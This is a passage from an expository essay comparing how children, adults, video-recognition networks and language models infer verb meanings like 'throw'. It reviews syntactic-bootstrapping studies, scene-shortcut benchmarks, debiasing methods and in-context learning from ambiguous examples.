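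The children also saw a rabbit hand a ball to an elephant. Some heard that the rabbit "ziffs a ball to the elephant", which should suggest giving. Others heard that the elephant "ziffs a ball from the rabbit", which should suggest taking. Across six such scenes, 71 of the 84 relevant answers fitted the sentence the child had heard.

The children could not have worked out from the frame alone whether the puppet meant "chase" or "flee", since both verbs can take a subject and an object. They had to combine the order of the nouns with what the animals were doing. They also already knew words for chasing and running away, so they were choosing between familiar ideas. Even so, this is strong evidence that children can use a sentence to tell which of two descriptions of the same event a verb expresses.

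A sentence can make people choose a meaning they would not have thought of first. Adults watched a man named Larry pound a book with his elbow. They thought "moaking" meant pounding when they heard the verb with no sentence structure to guide them, and also when they heard "This is Larry moaking the book". When they heard "This is the book moaking Larry", they said it meant hurting.

### What toddlers take from the nouns

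Four-year-olds already know a good deal of grammar. Sentences can help children learn their early verbs only if much younger children can use them too. Researchers test this in toddlers by playing a sentence while showing two videos side by side, and measuring how long the child looks at each.

Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found that 17-month-olds, many of whom had never put two words together, could use the order of nouns to tell who was doing what to whom. When they heard that Big Bird was tickling Cookie Monster, they looked longer at a video of this than at one of Cookie Monster tickling Big Bird.

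The number of nouns in a sentence can also guide toddlers. In a study that Chen and colleagues describe, one video showed a woman turning another woman on a swivel chair, and the other showed a woman bouncing on a yoga ball. Children aged 19 and 21 months who heard "She is gorping her" were more likely to look at the video with two people.

Letitia Naigles gave two-year-olds a harder test, putting both events in one scene. A person dressed as a rabbit pushed someone dressed as a duck into a squat while both made big circles with their free arms. Some children heard "The rabbit is gorping the duck", and others heard "The rabbit and the duck are gorping". The two actions then appeared on separate screens, and the voice asked the children to find gorping. Those who had heard the first sentence favoured the pushing, and those who had heard the second favoured the arm circles.

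Both sentences name both animals, so the children must have used more than the total number of nouns. An experiment with 27-month-olds makes it less likely that the children simply noticed whether a noun followed the verb. It compared "Big Bird is turning Cookie Monster" and "Big Bird is turning with Cookie Monster", which both have a noun after the verb. Almost every child looked longest at the right video, which showed one character turning the other for the first sentence and the two turning side by side for the second.

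Two-year-olds will change the meaning of a verb they know to fit a sentence. When an experimenter asked them to use toys to act out "Noah comes the elephant to the ark", they made Noah bring the elephant. The child who said "I come it closer" while moving a bowl was also using "come" to mean "bring". Melissa Bowerman found many such uses in children's own speech.

These experiments show that toddlers can use a sentence to pick out an event, or at least a type of event. They don't show exactly what the children thought the verb meant. In Naigles's experiment, a child who took "gorp" to mean "push", "touch" or "make someone squat" would have looked at the same screen. Gleitman notes that no sentence frame could distinguish squatting from making circles with one's arms, so the children could only have learned about those movements by watching.

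### Pinker's reply

Pinker (1994), in *How could a child use verb syntax to learn verb semantics?*, distinguished a verb's *perspective* from its *content*. He concluded that a frame might help a child work out the perspective, but he found no evidence that learning the content in other ways is limited in principle.

"Chase" and "flee" differ mainly in perspective. The meaning of "throw" includes the grip, the release and the flight, and sentence frames are much less useful for learning these, since "Bob kicked Bill the ball" has the same frame as "Bob threw Bill the ball". English speakers don't say "Bob propelled Bill the ball", so a learner might notice that "throw" and "propel" behave differently. But these sentences would not correct a learner who thought "throw" meant sending something off in any way, including by kicking it.

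Gleitman had already accepted much of this. She wrote that frames could not distinguish "break", "tear", "shatter" and "crumble", and she expected children to learn those differences from objects and events. She also held that children use both kinds of evidence. The remaining disagreement is over how much a child could learn by comparing situations. Her examples show that a child who relies on watching will sometimes need unusual scenes, or a great many of them, and may not learn "think" at all, but they don't rule out the child learning what a throw looks like.

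Pinker also asked how children could know the structure of sentences before they knew what the words meant. One answer is that they start with nouns. A child who has learned "rabbit" and "duck" by watching can notice where these words appear in a sentence and use this to work out the grammar. It is harder to explain how children know that the subject usually names the one who acts. Gleitman calls the origin of such rules the largest problem for her theory. She suggests that some of them may seem natural to a child from the start, but languages differ in how they connect meaning with structure, so children must learn at least part of that connection.

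### Guessing the missing word

*Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning* (Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues, 1998) tested how much people can learn about a word's meaning from scenes and from sentences. The participants were university students, who could make hundreds of guesses and would not fail simply because a concept was too difficult for them. The method, called the *human simulation paradigm*, gives adults some of the information available to a child and asks them to guess a word the parent said.

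In the first experiment, 84 students watched muted videos of mothers playing with children aged 18 to 24 months. A beep sounded whenever the mother said a particular word. The students knew whether it was a noun or a verb, and they guessed the word after each of six beeps. The words were the 24 most common nouns and 24 most common verbs in the recordings, and each student tried eight nouns and eight verbs.

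By the end, students had guessed 45% of the nouns and 15% of the verbs. Every noun had at least one correct guess, but nobody guessed "know", "like", "love", "say", "think", "have", "make" or "pop". When judges accepted any answer that seemed to refer to the right object or action, the scores rose to 52.5% and 25.9%.

Gillette and colleagues asked other students to rate how easily each word brought an image to mind. Once they accounted for these ratings, the difference between nouns and verbs was no longer detectable. The nouns mothers use mostly name things a child can see, while their verbs include "want" and "think". On this evidence, a verb for a visible action, such as "throw", should be one of the easier verbs to learn by watching.

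The students improved as they saw more examples, but for 18 of the 24 verbs their most common final answer was wrong. Of the wrong final guesses for verbs, 14.8% were "look" and 11.5% were "play", and vague answers like "look" became more common as the clips went on. If people keep only what all the scenes have in common, and some scenes don't show the action, they end up with a verb that fits almost anything. Gillette and colleagues suggest that children may partly avoid this because they hear a word at scattered times and forget the earlier scenes.

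Another experiment compared scenes with sentences, using 349 occasions on which mothers had said one of 24 common verbs. Each of six groups of 20 students received different information about the same occasions.

| What the students received | Verbs they identified |
|---|---|
| Muted video | 7.7% |
| The nouns from each sentence, in alphabetical order | 16.5% |
| Muted video and the list of nouns | 29% |
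| The sentences, with nonsense words for all nouns and verbs | 51.7% |
| The sentences, with a nonsense word for the mystery verb only | 75% |
| Those sentences and the muted video | 90.4% |

In the fourth condition, "Can you see if the dog is sleeping?" would have become something like "Can you gorp if the blick is meeping?" The students saw no scene and had no meaningful nouns, but they still identified over half the verbs. They got verbs of perception and thought, such as "see", "want" and "think", right 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the other verbs.

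This pattern supports both Gleitman and Pinker. Frames were most informative about verbs whose meanings are hardest to observe, as Gleitman predicted. They were much less informative about physical actions, which fits Pinker's view that frames provide little information about a verb's content. Gillette and colleagues agree that no frame can distinguish "freeze" from "burn".

The students also had a large advantage over a child, because they knew English grammar and already knew the verb they were looking for. Their high scores show that the sentences contain useful information, but not that a two-year-old can extract it. The students also had little reason to consider "propel", which hardly anyone says to a toddler, so even a perfect score on "throw" would not show that the evidence had ruled out "propel".

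A language model trained only on text is somewhat like the students who saw sentences without video. If it groups verbs correctly by meaning, that is evidence that text carries a lot of information about meaning. But students who work out "throw" from a sentence have seen people throw things and could recognise a throw by sight. Success with text alone would not show that the model could recognise one.

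### The same verb six times

The videos in the early human simulation studies showed the parent and child from across the room. Chen and colleagues report that Snedeker and Gleitman, among others, found that adults often could not work out a verb even after watching several such scenes. This seemed to be evidence against cross-situational learning. But a toddler sees much less of the room than the videos showed, and so has fewer things to choose between.

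Chen and colleagues therefore used recordings from cameras on the foreheads of children aged 12 to 25 months. They chose 11 verbs for visible actions: "shake", "hold", "eat", "fall", "drive", "turn", "put", "cut", "fit", "knock" and "stack". Each verb had six five-second clips, taken from at least three families and involving at least three different objects, which made 66 clips in all. A beep marked the moment when the parent said the verb. ("Throw" appeared only in the practice round.)

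Some adults watched the clips and heard only the beep. Others also heard the rest of the parent's sentence in a synthetic voice, so that they could not guess the verb from the parent's tone. The first experiment mixed the clips of different verbs. The second showed all six clips of a verb in a row, and the adults knew that the verb was the same each time.

| Order of the clips | Correct guesses from video alone | Correct guesses from video and sentence |
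|---|---|---|
| Verbs mixed together | 23% | 54% |
| Six clips of each verb in a row | 33% | 71% |

The sentence helped from the first clip. When the verbs were mixed together, 45 people who had only the video gave an average of 15.5 different answers per clip, while 60 people who also had the sentence gave 11. The video-only group were students in a laboratory and the other group took part online, which might have affected the results, so the researchers repeated the video-only test online. Accuracy in that test was 27%, still about half the accuracy with the sentence.

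Showing the clips of a verb in a row helped more gradually. People who had the sentence gave about ten different answers to the first clip of a verb but only about four to the sixth, and their accuracy was above 80% by the last few clips. People without the sentence also improved as they saw more clips, which gives Pinker some support, because they had only the situations to compare. But comparing situations helped more when people also had the sentence, and without it two-thirds of the guesses were still wrong.

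When the verb was "turn", people who had only the video were split between "turn" and "twist" after several clips. Most of the clips showed someone turning part of an object, such as the feet of a toy or a section of a Rubik's cube, which English speakers could also call twisting. The viewers had found the right action, but both verbs were true of nearly everything they had seen, so more clips of the same kind would not have helped them choose.

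With the sentences, more than half of the people agreed on "turn" by the last two clips. It was still the hardest of the 11 verbs in that condition, with 46% correct overall, compared with 91% for "fall". Chen and colleagues suggest that learners could distinguish "turn" from "twist" through more varied uses, such as a car turning left or a person twisting a towel. That would work because each verb has uses that the other lacks. It would not work in the same way for "throw" and "propel", because throwing something always involves propelling it.

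The experiment also can't show how much of the benefit came from frames. If someone hears "It can [beep] its tail", the structure suggests a verb with an object, but the word "tail" brings "wag" to mind. Participants had both kinds of clue and understood all the other words in the sentence.

Parents' sentences are often less complete than the ones toddlers hear in laboratories. The clips included "Shake it!", which leaves out who does the shaking, and in four of the 66 the parent said only the verb. A child who relied on counting nouns would often hear too few. Showing the clips in a row was more realistic than it may seem, because parents tend to repeat an action and its name several times before moving on.

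It is still uncertain whether toddlers can compare situations as these adults did. Chen and colleagues note that young children often fail when they have to point to the answer, but that studies measuring where children look suggest even infants keep track of which words and objects go together. A child may therefore have learned something about a verb from earlier scenes well before they can use that knowledge to answer a question.

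## What do neural networks learn from images and videos labelled with verbs?

A child learning "throw" can use the rest of the sentence and some knowledge of what the speaker is doing. A neural network trained to recognise actions usually gets only video clips, each with a label. It turns the pixels of a clip into a long list of numbers, then uses those numbers to compute a probability for each label. Training adjusts the network's weights over many thousands of clips to make the correct labels more probable. Nothing in this process indicates which part of a clip the label describes.

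Suppose every training clip labelled "throw" shows a baseball player throwing a ball on a field, while the clips with other labels show people swimming or cooking. The network could label every clip correctly by recognising the field, the ball or the uniform, without detecting that the player releases the ball. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut*. The examples underdetermine the concept here too, because "on a baseball field" fits the training labels as well as "throw" does.

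Each clip has a single label, so a clip labelled "swim" also serves as a negative example of "throw". Networks therefore get many more negative examples than children do. But a swimmer differs from a pitcher in dozens of ways, so the clip rules out very few possible meanings of "throw", like the sneeze shown to the five-feature learner.

The usual way of scoring errors also penalizes the network very little once it can predict the label well from one cue. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If the field alone raises *p* to 0.99, the penalty is about 0.01, and learning about the release can't reduce it by more than that.

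New clips from the same source also show baseball fields, so they won't reveal the problem. Only clips that contain some of the cues but not others can reveal it. The table shows how four hypotheses would classify three such clips.

| Test clip | Is it a throw? | "Baseball field" | "Ball in view" | "Arm swings" | "Object leaves the hand and flies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A player stands on the field, holding the ball | no | yes | yes | no | no |
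| A woman throws a shoe across a kitchen | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| A man in a kitchen swings a ball but keeps hold of it | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Researchers have built large test sets along these lines.

### A violinist on a baseball field

Researchers can test for a scene shortcut by painting over the person. If a network can still name the action, the surroundings must have been enough. But the network may still use the person when the person is visible. To find out which cue it relies on more, researchers need examples in which the person and the scene suggest different actions.

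Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, tested models on videos in which a person cut out of one clip appears against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. The models chose from five labels: the person's action, the action suggested by the background, and three unrelated actions. The models also labelled clips of people miming actions without the usual scene.

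| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action | Correct on mimed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (video classifier) | 35.8% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| CLIP (matches images with text) | 29.3% | 53.7% | 46.8% |
| SigLIP2 (matches images with text) | 25.5% | 58.9% | 49.0% |
| InternVL3-8B (language model with video input) | 40.3% | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3-78B (larger version) | 45.7% | 48.4% | 66.6% |

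Every model predicted the action associated with the background more often than the person's action. CLIP and SigLIP2 received only the middle frame, so they had no information about movement, but the other models received several frames.

With five options, the largest model chose one of the three unrelated labels only 6% of the time, so confusion over the odd look of a cut-out person on the wrong background can't be the main explanation for the results. Confusion better explains the results when Slow-Only had to choose from 400 labels. It named the person's action in 12% of clips, the background's in 26%, and something else in 62%.

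The scene misled the models most when it was distinctive. CLIP labelled 89% of the clips with a weather-forecast background as "presenting weather forecast", whatever the person was doing. It never made the corresponding mistake with backgrounds from clarinet videos, since people play the clarinet in many different places. A network trained on throws from many places would presumably rely less on the field to recognize throwing.

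Larger versions of InternVL3 named the person's action more often than smaller ones, but were about as likely to choose the action suggested by the background. Giving the model more frames increased the first kind of answer and reduced the second. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the input showing too little of the movement, although the largest model still made many mistakes.

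### Throwing and pretending to throw

A mimed throw has an arm swing but no ball. A model that labels it "throw" isn't relying on the field or the ball. It can't be relying on the release either, because nothing leaves the hand, so it may have learned that "throw" means "swing the arm".

An older dataset addresses that hypothesis. For *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) asked 1,133 crowd workers to film themselves acting out templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" with objects they chose themselves. The dataset has 108,499 clips with 174 labels. The researchers put all of a worker's clips in the same part of the dataset, so a network could not do well on the test clips by recognising a living room it had seen in training.

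Goyal and colleagues worried that networks would "cheat" by identifying the object in one frame and guessing the action from the position of the hand or the shaking of the camera. They therefore grouped similar actions and encouraged workers to film several of them with the same object. Some groups included pretended actions. *Group Contextualization for Video Recognition* (2022) lists labels including "Throwing something", "Throwing something onto a surface" and "Pretending to throw something".

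A pretended throw is close to what Winston called a near miss. The same person may stand in the same room and swing the same cup, and the main difference is that the cup stays in the hand. The dataset also has labels for pushing, so a clip of someone pushing a cup along a table counts as a negative example of "throw", which is evidence against the meaning "propel". To rule out "send something flying by any means", the network would also need clips of objects flying off a foot or a bat under some other label.

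The networks of 2017 did badly. The best of them got 55% right when the researchers merged easy labels into ten groups, and 36% with 40 labels. With all 174 labels, a network got 11.5% right. Goyal and colleagues thought that ambiguous labels made the networks look worse than they were. Someone who throws a cup onto a sofa has both thrown something and thrown it onto a surface, but only one of these labels counts as correct. The bystander's "throw" in the park was ambiguous in the same way.

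Results have improved a great deal since then. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduced a video encoder, a network that turns clips into numerical descriptions other programs can use. It learned from unlabelled video by predicting the descriptions of hidden parts from the visible parts. The researchers kept several encoders fixed and trained a small classifier on the output of each, using labels from a newer version of Something-Something and from Kinetics, a collection of videos of everyday human actions.

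| Encoder | What it learned from | Something-Something | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images | 50.7% | 83.6% |
| SigLIP2 | images and text | 49.9% | 87.3% |
| Perception Encoder | images and text | 55.4% | 88.5% |
| InternVideo2 | mainly video and text | 69.7% | 89.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | mainly video, without text | 75.3% | 86.6% |

A version of V-JEPA 2 with sharper images and more frames reached 77.3% on Something-Something.

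These encoders score similarly on Kinetics but differ more on Something-Something. A single frame is often enough to identify a Kinetics action, whereas most Something-Something labels depend on how the frames change. The encoders differ in training data as well as training method, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of predicting hidden video. It does show that we can infer little about whether a network registers movement from a high score on ordinary action videos.

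### Punching a bag and punching a person

Three-year-olds who learn a verb with one object often won't apply it to another. Materzynska and colleagues gave networks a similar test in 2020 with the Something-Else dataset, which pairs familiar actions with new objects. For example, a network trained on videos of people throwing balls and cups might have to recognise someone throwing a shoe.

In *Punching Bag vs. Punching Person*, Abdullah, Claypoole and colleagues (2025) varied the whole context, not just the object. They took broad verbs such as "punch" and divided the specific actions under each verb into two sets. A network might learn "punch" from videos of people punching bags and then have to recognise it when someone punches a person. The researchers tested 13 models on videos from Kinetics and Something-Something, and on computer-generated videos of moving shapes. Every model did worse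 in the new contexts. AIM, which adapts an image model to video, was among the best.

| Videos | Number of verbs | AIM, familiar contexts | AIM, new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shapes | 20 | 99.1% | 70.2% |
| Kinetics | 41 | 95.0% | 63.7% |
| Something-Something | 26 | 79.9% | 45.8% |

Random guessing among 26 verbs would be right about 4% of the time, so AIM had learned something that carried over. But its accuracy fell by around 30 percentage points on each set of videos.

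Shortcuts may not explain all of this loss. The Kinetics verb "cleaning" covers cleaning floors and cleaning gutters, which involve different movements. Even a learner that watched only the movement might not infer from videos of people cleaning floors that cleaning gutters counts too. The moving shapes are a better test in this respect, because Abdullah and colleagues could keep the motion consistent while changing the objects and backgrounds. When they replaced the realistic backgrounds with plain ones, the combined score for familiar and new contexts rose for all 13 models.

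The model EZ-CLIP was right less than 30% of the time on some broad Kinetics verbs in new contexts, but over 70% of the time when choosing among full descriptions of the same actions. This is surprising because one would expect the longer list of specific labels to be harder. The full descriptions probably helped because they named things such as goats and candles, so the model may have found the right verb by recognising those things. Maps of its attention showed it concentrating on them.

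Larger models generally did better on Kinetics, where objects and scenery help, but on Something-Something they were about level with smaller ones.

### Learning "throw" in a virtual kitchen

In all these datasets, somebody has either checked that the clip shows what the label describes or filmed the clip to match the label. Parents' speech matches what a child sees much less reliably. Ebert and Pavlick (2020), in *A Visuospatial Dataset for Naturalistic Verb Learning*, recreated some of this mismatch in virtual reality. Eighteen students and faculty members wore headsets and did chores in a virtual kitchen while talking as if to a young child. This produced 152 minutes of video, about 18,000 words, and the exact position of every object 90 times a second.

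The researchers chose 14 verbs that children learn early, including "throw", "drop" and "hold". For each use of a verb, they took the next five seconds of video as an example. In a sample they checked, only about 40% of the verb clips showed the action, while 80% of the noun clips showed the object. For "throw" the figure was 60%, but they checked at most five clips per word.

They compared two ways of describing a clip. One used a vision network trained on photographs. The other recorded the path and speed of whichever object moved most, and its position relative to the person's head. Each had two versions, only one of which used the verbs when compressing the descriptions. The models then chose a verb for each of 189 clips from two new participants, and a choice counted as correct if at least one of two judges thought it described the clip.

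The best two models scored 40% and random guessing scored 32%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Guessing scored this high because people in a kitchen are nearly always walking, holding or getting something, so several verbs are true of the same clip. One of the position-based models scored only 20%.

"Throw" was among the failures. The photograph-based model without verb supervision chose it for 36 clips and was right 8% of the time. One position-based model chose it for 25 clips and was never right, and the other chose it for 16 clips and was right 6% of the time.

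Ebert and Pavlick's explanation is that associating words with scenes works reasonably well for nouns but is too simple for verbs. Drawing on research with people, they suggest that verb learning relies on nouns and grammar the learner already knows. This fits the earlier finding that adults identified far more verbs from sentences than from muted video. But Ebert and Pavlick didn't give any of their models sentences, so their results can't show how much sentences would have helped.

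The trouble with "throw" may also have a simpler cause. The position-based models described one object and its relation to the head. They had no features for whether a hand touched the object or whether anything supported it, which are the conditions Siskind needed to define a throw. A model could have inferred at least some of this from the hand positions in the recordings, but was unlikely to do so with only 25 uses of "throw" to learn from.

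### Pairs of videos that look almost the same

More recent tests mostly use models that combine vision with language and can answer questions about a video. Another difficulty is that these models may guess the answer from the wording of the question. For example, a person could probably answer "What does the pitcher do with the ball?" without watching the video.

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) includes a test with blank videos, for which the correct answer is that one can't tell. A model that answers as if it had seen something must be relying on the words. Five people who took the test were right every time, and they scored 94.9% on videos whose parts had been rearranged.

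Another approach is to change only the verb. SVO-Probes does this with pairs of still images, so a model might have to tell a woman throwing a ball from a woman holding one. Recognising the woman and the ball doesn't help, but a still image can't show whether the ball ever left her hand. *InstrAct* (2026) applies a similar idea to 2,000 instructional videos, where the model has to choose among ten captions that mention the same objects and setting but different actions. If the video shows someone whisking eggs, recognising the eggs doesn't narrow the choice. A single well-chosen frame might, though, because a whisk in a bowl of eggs strongly suggests whisking.

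*TimeBlind* (2026) goes further by pairing videos that look nearly identical frame by frame, with an average similarity of 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. The videos in each pair differ in how events unfold over time, so neither the setting nor the objects should reveal the answer. The test has 600 instances, each with four two-choice questions, and random guessing gets all four right about 6.3% of the time (½ × ½ × ½ × ½).

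| | Instances correct |
|---|---|
| People | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (best model tested) | 48.2% |
| Molmo2-8B (best open model tested) | 31.2% |
| Guessing | 6.3% |

This scoring is strict. If Gemini 3 Pro's errors were independent of one another, getting 48% of instances right would correspond to getting about 83% of individual questions right. By the same calculation, people would get 99.5% of the questions right, so the model would still do worse than people. These results date from February 2026 and don't show what the best current systems can do, because companies have released stronger models since.

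Smaller open models have improved, though unevenly. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) attached language models to V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, and trained them partly on altered videos. They compared these models with other open models on Vinoground, which includes a test of whether a model can tell apart videos that differ in the order of events. The other models, which had up to about 8 billion weights, got at most 45% of the video pairs right. One of the new models, with 4 billion weights, got 67%, but a larger one got only 39%.

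Their 4-billion-weight model also scored 92% on multiple-choice questions about Something-Something actions, compared with at most 68% for the other open models. This score is weaker evidence of a general understanding of verbs, because Kim and colleagues had used training clips from the same dataset. When they reversed or mirrored ordinary test videos, the model answered correctly for both the original and the altered version only about half the time.

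### More information or better assumptions?

Researchers can stop a network from learning "baseball field" when it should learn "throw" either by giving it examples that the wrong hypothesis doesn't fit or by building in a preference for the right one.

In 2019, *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019) described a method of the second kind. During training, a program covers the person with a patch of the video's average colour, and the network learns to be as uncertain as possible about the action. If it assigns probability pₖ to label *k*, its uncertainty is

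H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

which is greatest when every label is equally likely. A network trained this way can't satisfy the requirement while using the field to recognise throws. The method assumes that the scene should never be enough to identify an action. That suits "throw", but it is less obviously right for "swim", because someone who makes swimming strokes on a carpet isn't swimming.

Zhou and colleagues compared several remedies on a smaller set of 50 actions. They fed the network either the person without the background or both the person and the full video. They also pasted people onto unrelated backgrounds to make additional training clips.

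| What the network received | Ordinary videos, correct | Swapped videos, person's action | Swapped videos, background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full video | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% |
| Person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| Full video and person | 52.2% | 12.8% | 20.4% |
| Full video, with extra pasted clips in training | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% |
| Full video and person, with extra pasted clips in training | 39.7% | 24.3% | 7.7% |

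Removing the background almost eliminated the errors it caused, but also halved accuracy on ordinary videos. We would expect this if the background is useful evidence. People throw things more often on baseball fields than in swimming pools, so using the background helps a network label ordinary videos. This shortcut is a mistake only if we want the network to learn what the word means.

Showing only the person could also remove the ball along with the background, and a real throw would then look much the same as a pretend one.

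The researchers made the pasted clips on the assumption that changing the scene leaves the action unchanged, and the network learned that assumption from the clips. They show people doing familiar things in unfamiliar places, but nobody observed a violinist in those places. Varied objects would similarly teach a network that had associated "throw" with balls that changing the object leaves the action unchanged. If people had filmed real throws of shoes and cups, choosing their own objects as the Something-Something workers did, the examples would also provide evidence about how people use the verb.

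A simpler remedy for language models is to tell them what to look at. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to consider only the person, it chose the action suggested by the background 4.75 percentage points less often. Instructions that another model had refined over 20 rounds reduced this rate by up to 9.85 points. The instructions give the model information about which description the questioner has in mind, much as an experimenter's gesture helped three-year-olds attend to a movement.

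Kim and colleagues varied both the learner's assumptions and its training examples in the same experiment. They varied the assumptions by comparing two encoders. SigLIP had learned to match single images with text, while V-JEPA had learned to predict missing parts of videos. They varied the examples by training some models only on captions and ordinary questions, and others on a mixture that also included altered videos. Some clips were reversed, so that a person opening a rice cooker appeared to close it. The two versions need different answers even though they show the same person, kitchen and cooker. Other alterations changed the speed of a clip or the order of events. The altered videos made up about 6% of the training material.

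The table shows accuracy, measured partway through training, on ordinary test questions about speed and direction and on a test with speed differences that were absent from training.

| Encoder | Altered videos in training? | Speed | Direction | New speed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | no | 34.0% | 39.9% | 35.0% |
| SigLIP | yes | 45.4% | 40.0% | 34.8% |
| V-JEPA | no | 32.4% | 59.7% | 33.5% |
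| V-JEPA | yes | 65.3% | 63.3% | 91.5% |

(Guessing on the special test would give 33.3%.)

The choice of encoder made most of the difference to accuracy on direction, but recognizing speed required both the video encoder and the altered examples. Without those examples, the V-JEPA model did no better than guessing on new speed differences, even though a simple classifier could get the answer from the encoder's output 87% of the time. The language model could answer ordinary questions without information about speed, so it hadn't learned to use it.

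The altered videos helped less with SigLIP because its encoder processed each frame separately, so the rest of the network had to detect movement by comparing frames. By the end of training, the model with SigLIP reached 56% on new speed differences, compared with 99% for V-JEPA.

A suitable encoder can also reduce the number of examples needed. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced the first V-JEPA, reported good results from few labelled examples. Kim and colleagues found that eight pairs of clips, each an original and a half-speed copy, were enough to distinguish the speeds of new clips 66% or 77% of the time, depending on the size of the V-JEPA encoder. With SigLIP, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. A child might plausibly see eight examples, but the V-JEPA encoders had already learned from a great deal of unlabelled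 video.

Object tracks, which record where each object is in every frame, are harder to classify because they supply measurements that a network might not extract from pixels, but somebody has to decide which objects and relations to include. Ebert and Pavlick's models were given exact positions and still failed on "throw". Abdullah and colleagues instead gave the network separate branches for the broad verb and the specific action. This improved the combined score for familiar and new contexts by about two or three percentage points on the moving shapes and Something-Something, and by less than half a point on Kinetics.

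Contrasting examples seem to teach mainly the contrast they contain. When Kim and colleagues trained a model only to tell whether a clip was running forwards or backwards, instead of using their varied alterations, it learned to answer correctly 96% of the time, but its average score on the other tests did not improve. Similarly, training on reversed or slowed-down throws could teach a network a lot about movement without teaching it that a kick isn't a throw.

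## What do large models infer from a few ambiguous examples?

A vision network learns a verb from thousands of labelled clips, each of which changes its weights a little. A large language model can also pick up a rule from a handful of examples in its *prompt*, the text it receives before it answers. Someone might give it these four sentences and labels:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| Maya threw a ball | yes |
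| Omar threw a ball | yes |
| Maya carried a box | no |
| Omar folded a towel | no |

The prompt ends with "Maya threw a shoe" and leaves the label blank. The model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given all the text so far, and uses those probabilities to answer "yes" or "no". During this process, called *in-context learning*, the model's weights don't change, so it retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone.

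"Someone throws something" and "there is a ball" both fit all four labels, but they give different answers for the shoe. A model that answers "yes" has used the first rule, and one that answers "no" has used the second. Such ambiguous prompts are easy to write by accident. For example, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) includes the pair "menu: menu", which is both a correct English-to-French translation and a correct copy.

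### Praise or films?

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used this design to test two versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight reviews praising films, labelled 1, and eight criticising restaurants, labelled 0. The labels could therefore stand for praise and criticism, or for films and restaurants. The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 reviews for which the two rules gave opposite answers, such as praise for a restaurant.

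Both versions mostly classified the reviews by praise and criticism. They did the same when the rival rule was based on the review's length, its final punctuation mark or whether it contained the word "food". But the preference depended on the task and on the model's training. When judging whether one sentence followed from another, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow cues, such as shared words, while the version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions relied on the meaning.

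Si and colleagues next tried to steer the models towards the less usual rule. They used meaningful labels such as "short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1, stated the rule at the start, explained each example in terms of the rule, or replaced half the examples with ones that fitted only that rule. The table gives the percentage of test items on which the models followed the less usual rule, averaged over tasks.

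| Help in the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful labels | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanation of each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Eight unambiguous examples | 65.5% | 51.6% |

In the last row, the instruction-trained model still followed the usual rule on nearly half the test items after eight unambiguous examples. This is surprising because a learner that discards every hypothesis an example contradicts would have dropped that rule after the first one. Si and colleagues suggest that models may partly use the examples to recognise a familiar task, instead of working out the rule from them. Some of the rules may also have been hard for the models to apply. With sentence pairs, meaningful labels raised the instruction-trained model's score from 29% to 96% when the rule was whether the text came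 from a government document or from fiction. They didn't help when the rule was whether the sentences shared words.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, had earlier given a similar problem to people as well as models. A sentence such as "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place, and the label X could stand for either. Given two examples and an instruction that didn't name the category, people had to guess and were right about half the time, except when the label depended on whether the sentence contained "not". People always got that task right, apparently because, unlike the models, they assumed that a "not" had to matter.

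The researchers also gave people and models up to 20 examples, one at a time. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of separating the two rules, so after ten examples only about one prompt in 500 should still be ambiguous. The best model was the same instruction-trained version of GPT-3 that Si and colleagues later used. It did better than the people, who may have been tired by the end, but both did worse than an ideal learner that guesses until the examples separate the rules and then makes no mistakes.

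Further training on ambiguous prompts can make a model better at inferring the intended task. Tamkin and colleagues trained the original GPT-3 further on 272 such prompts from four of their six tasks, and it caught up with the instruction-trained model on the other two. Training on similar prompts in which only one feature varied gave no improvement. With those prompts, the model never had to work out which example showed the feature that mattered.

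These models are long out of date, and their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The design is still useful, and researchers have since used it to study how models learn new words.

### A new word from a few uses

Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, taught made-up names to versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o, which accept both pictures and text. If a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", a yellow cube could be either. The models tended to choose the name that matched the shape, as people do, and did so more often when the examples were photographs than when they were written descriptions.

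When the examples were descriptions, the models gave more weight to colour after "an object that has color red and shape cube" than when the shape came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models treat the order as a hint. Unlike a photograph, which shows every feature of an object, a description includes only what the writer chose to mention, and writers tend to begin with what matters. The same would apply to a throw. "A woman threw a ball" mentions the woman, the action and the ball but leaves out the grass and the fence, so a model that reads about throwing has an easier packaging problem than a child who watches it.

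In another task, the models learned just one name from three objects of the same shape and colour. When given descriptions of the objects, Claude and GPT-4o did not extend the name to anything of a different shape or colour, which is consistent with the subset principle.

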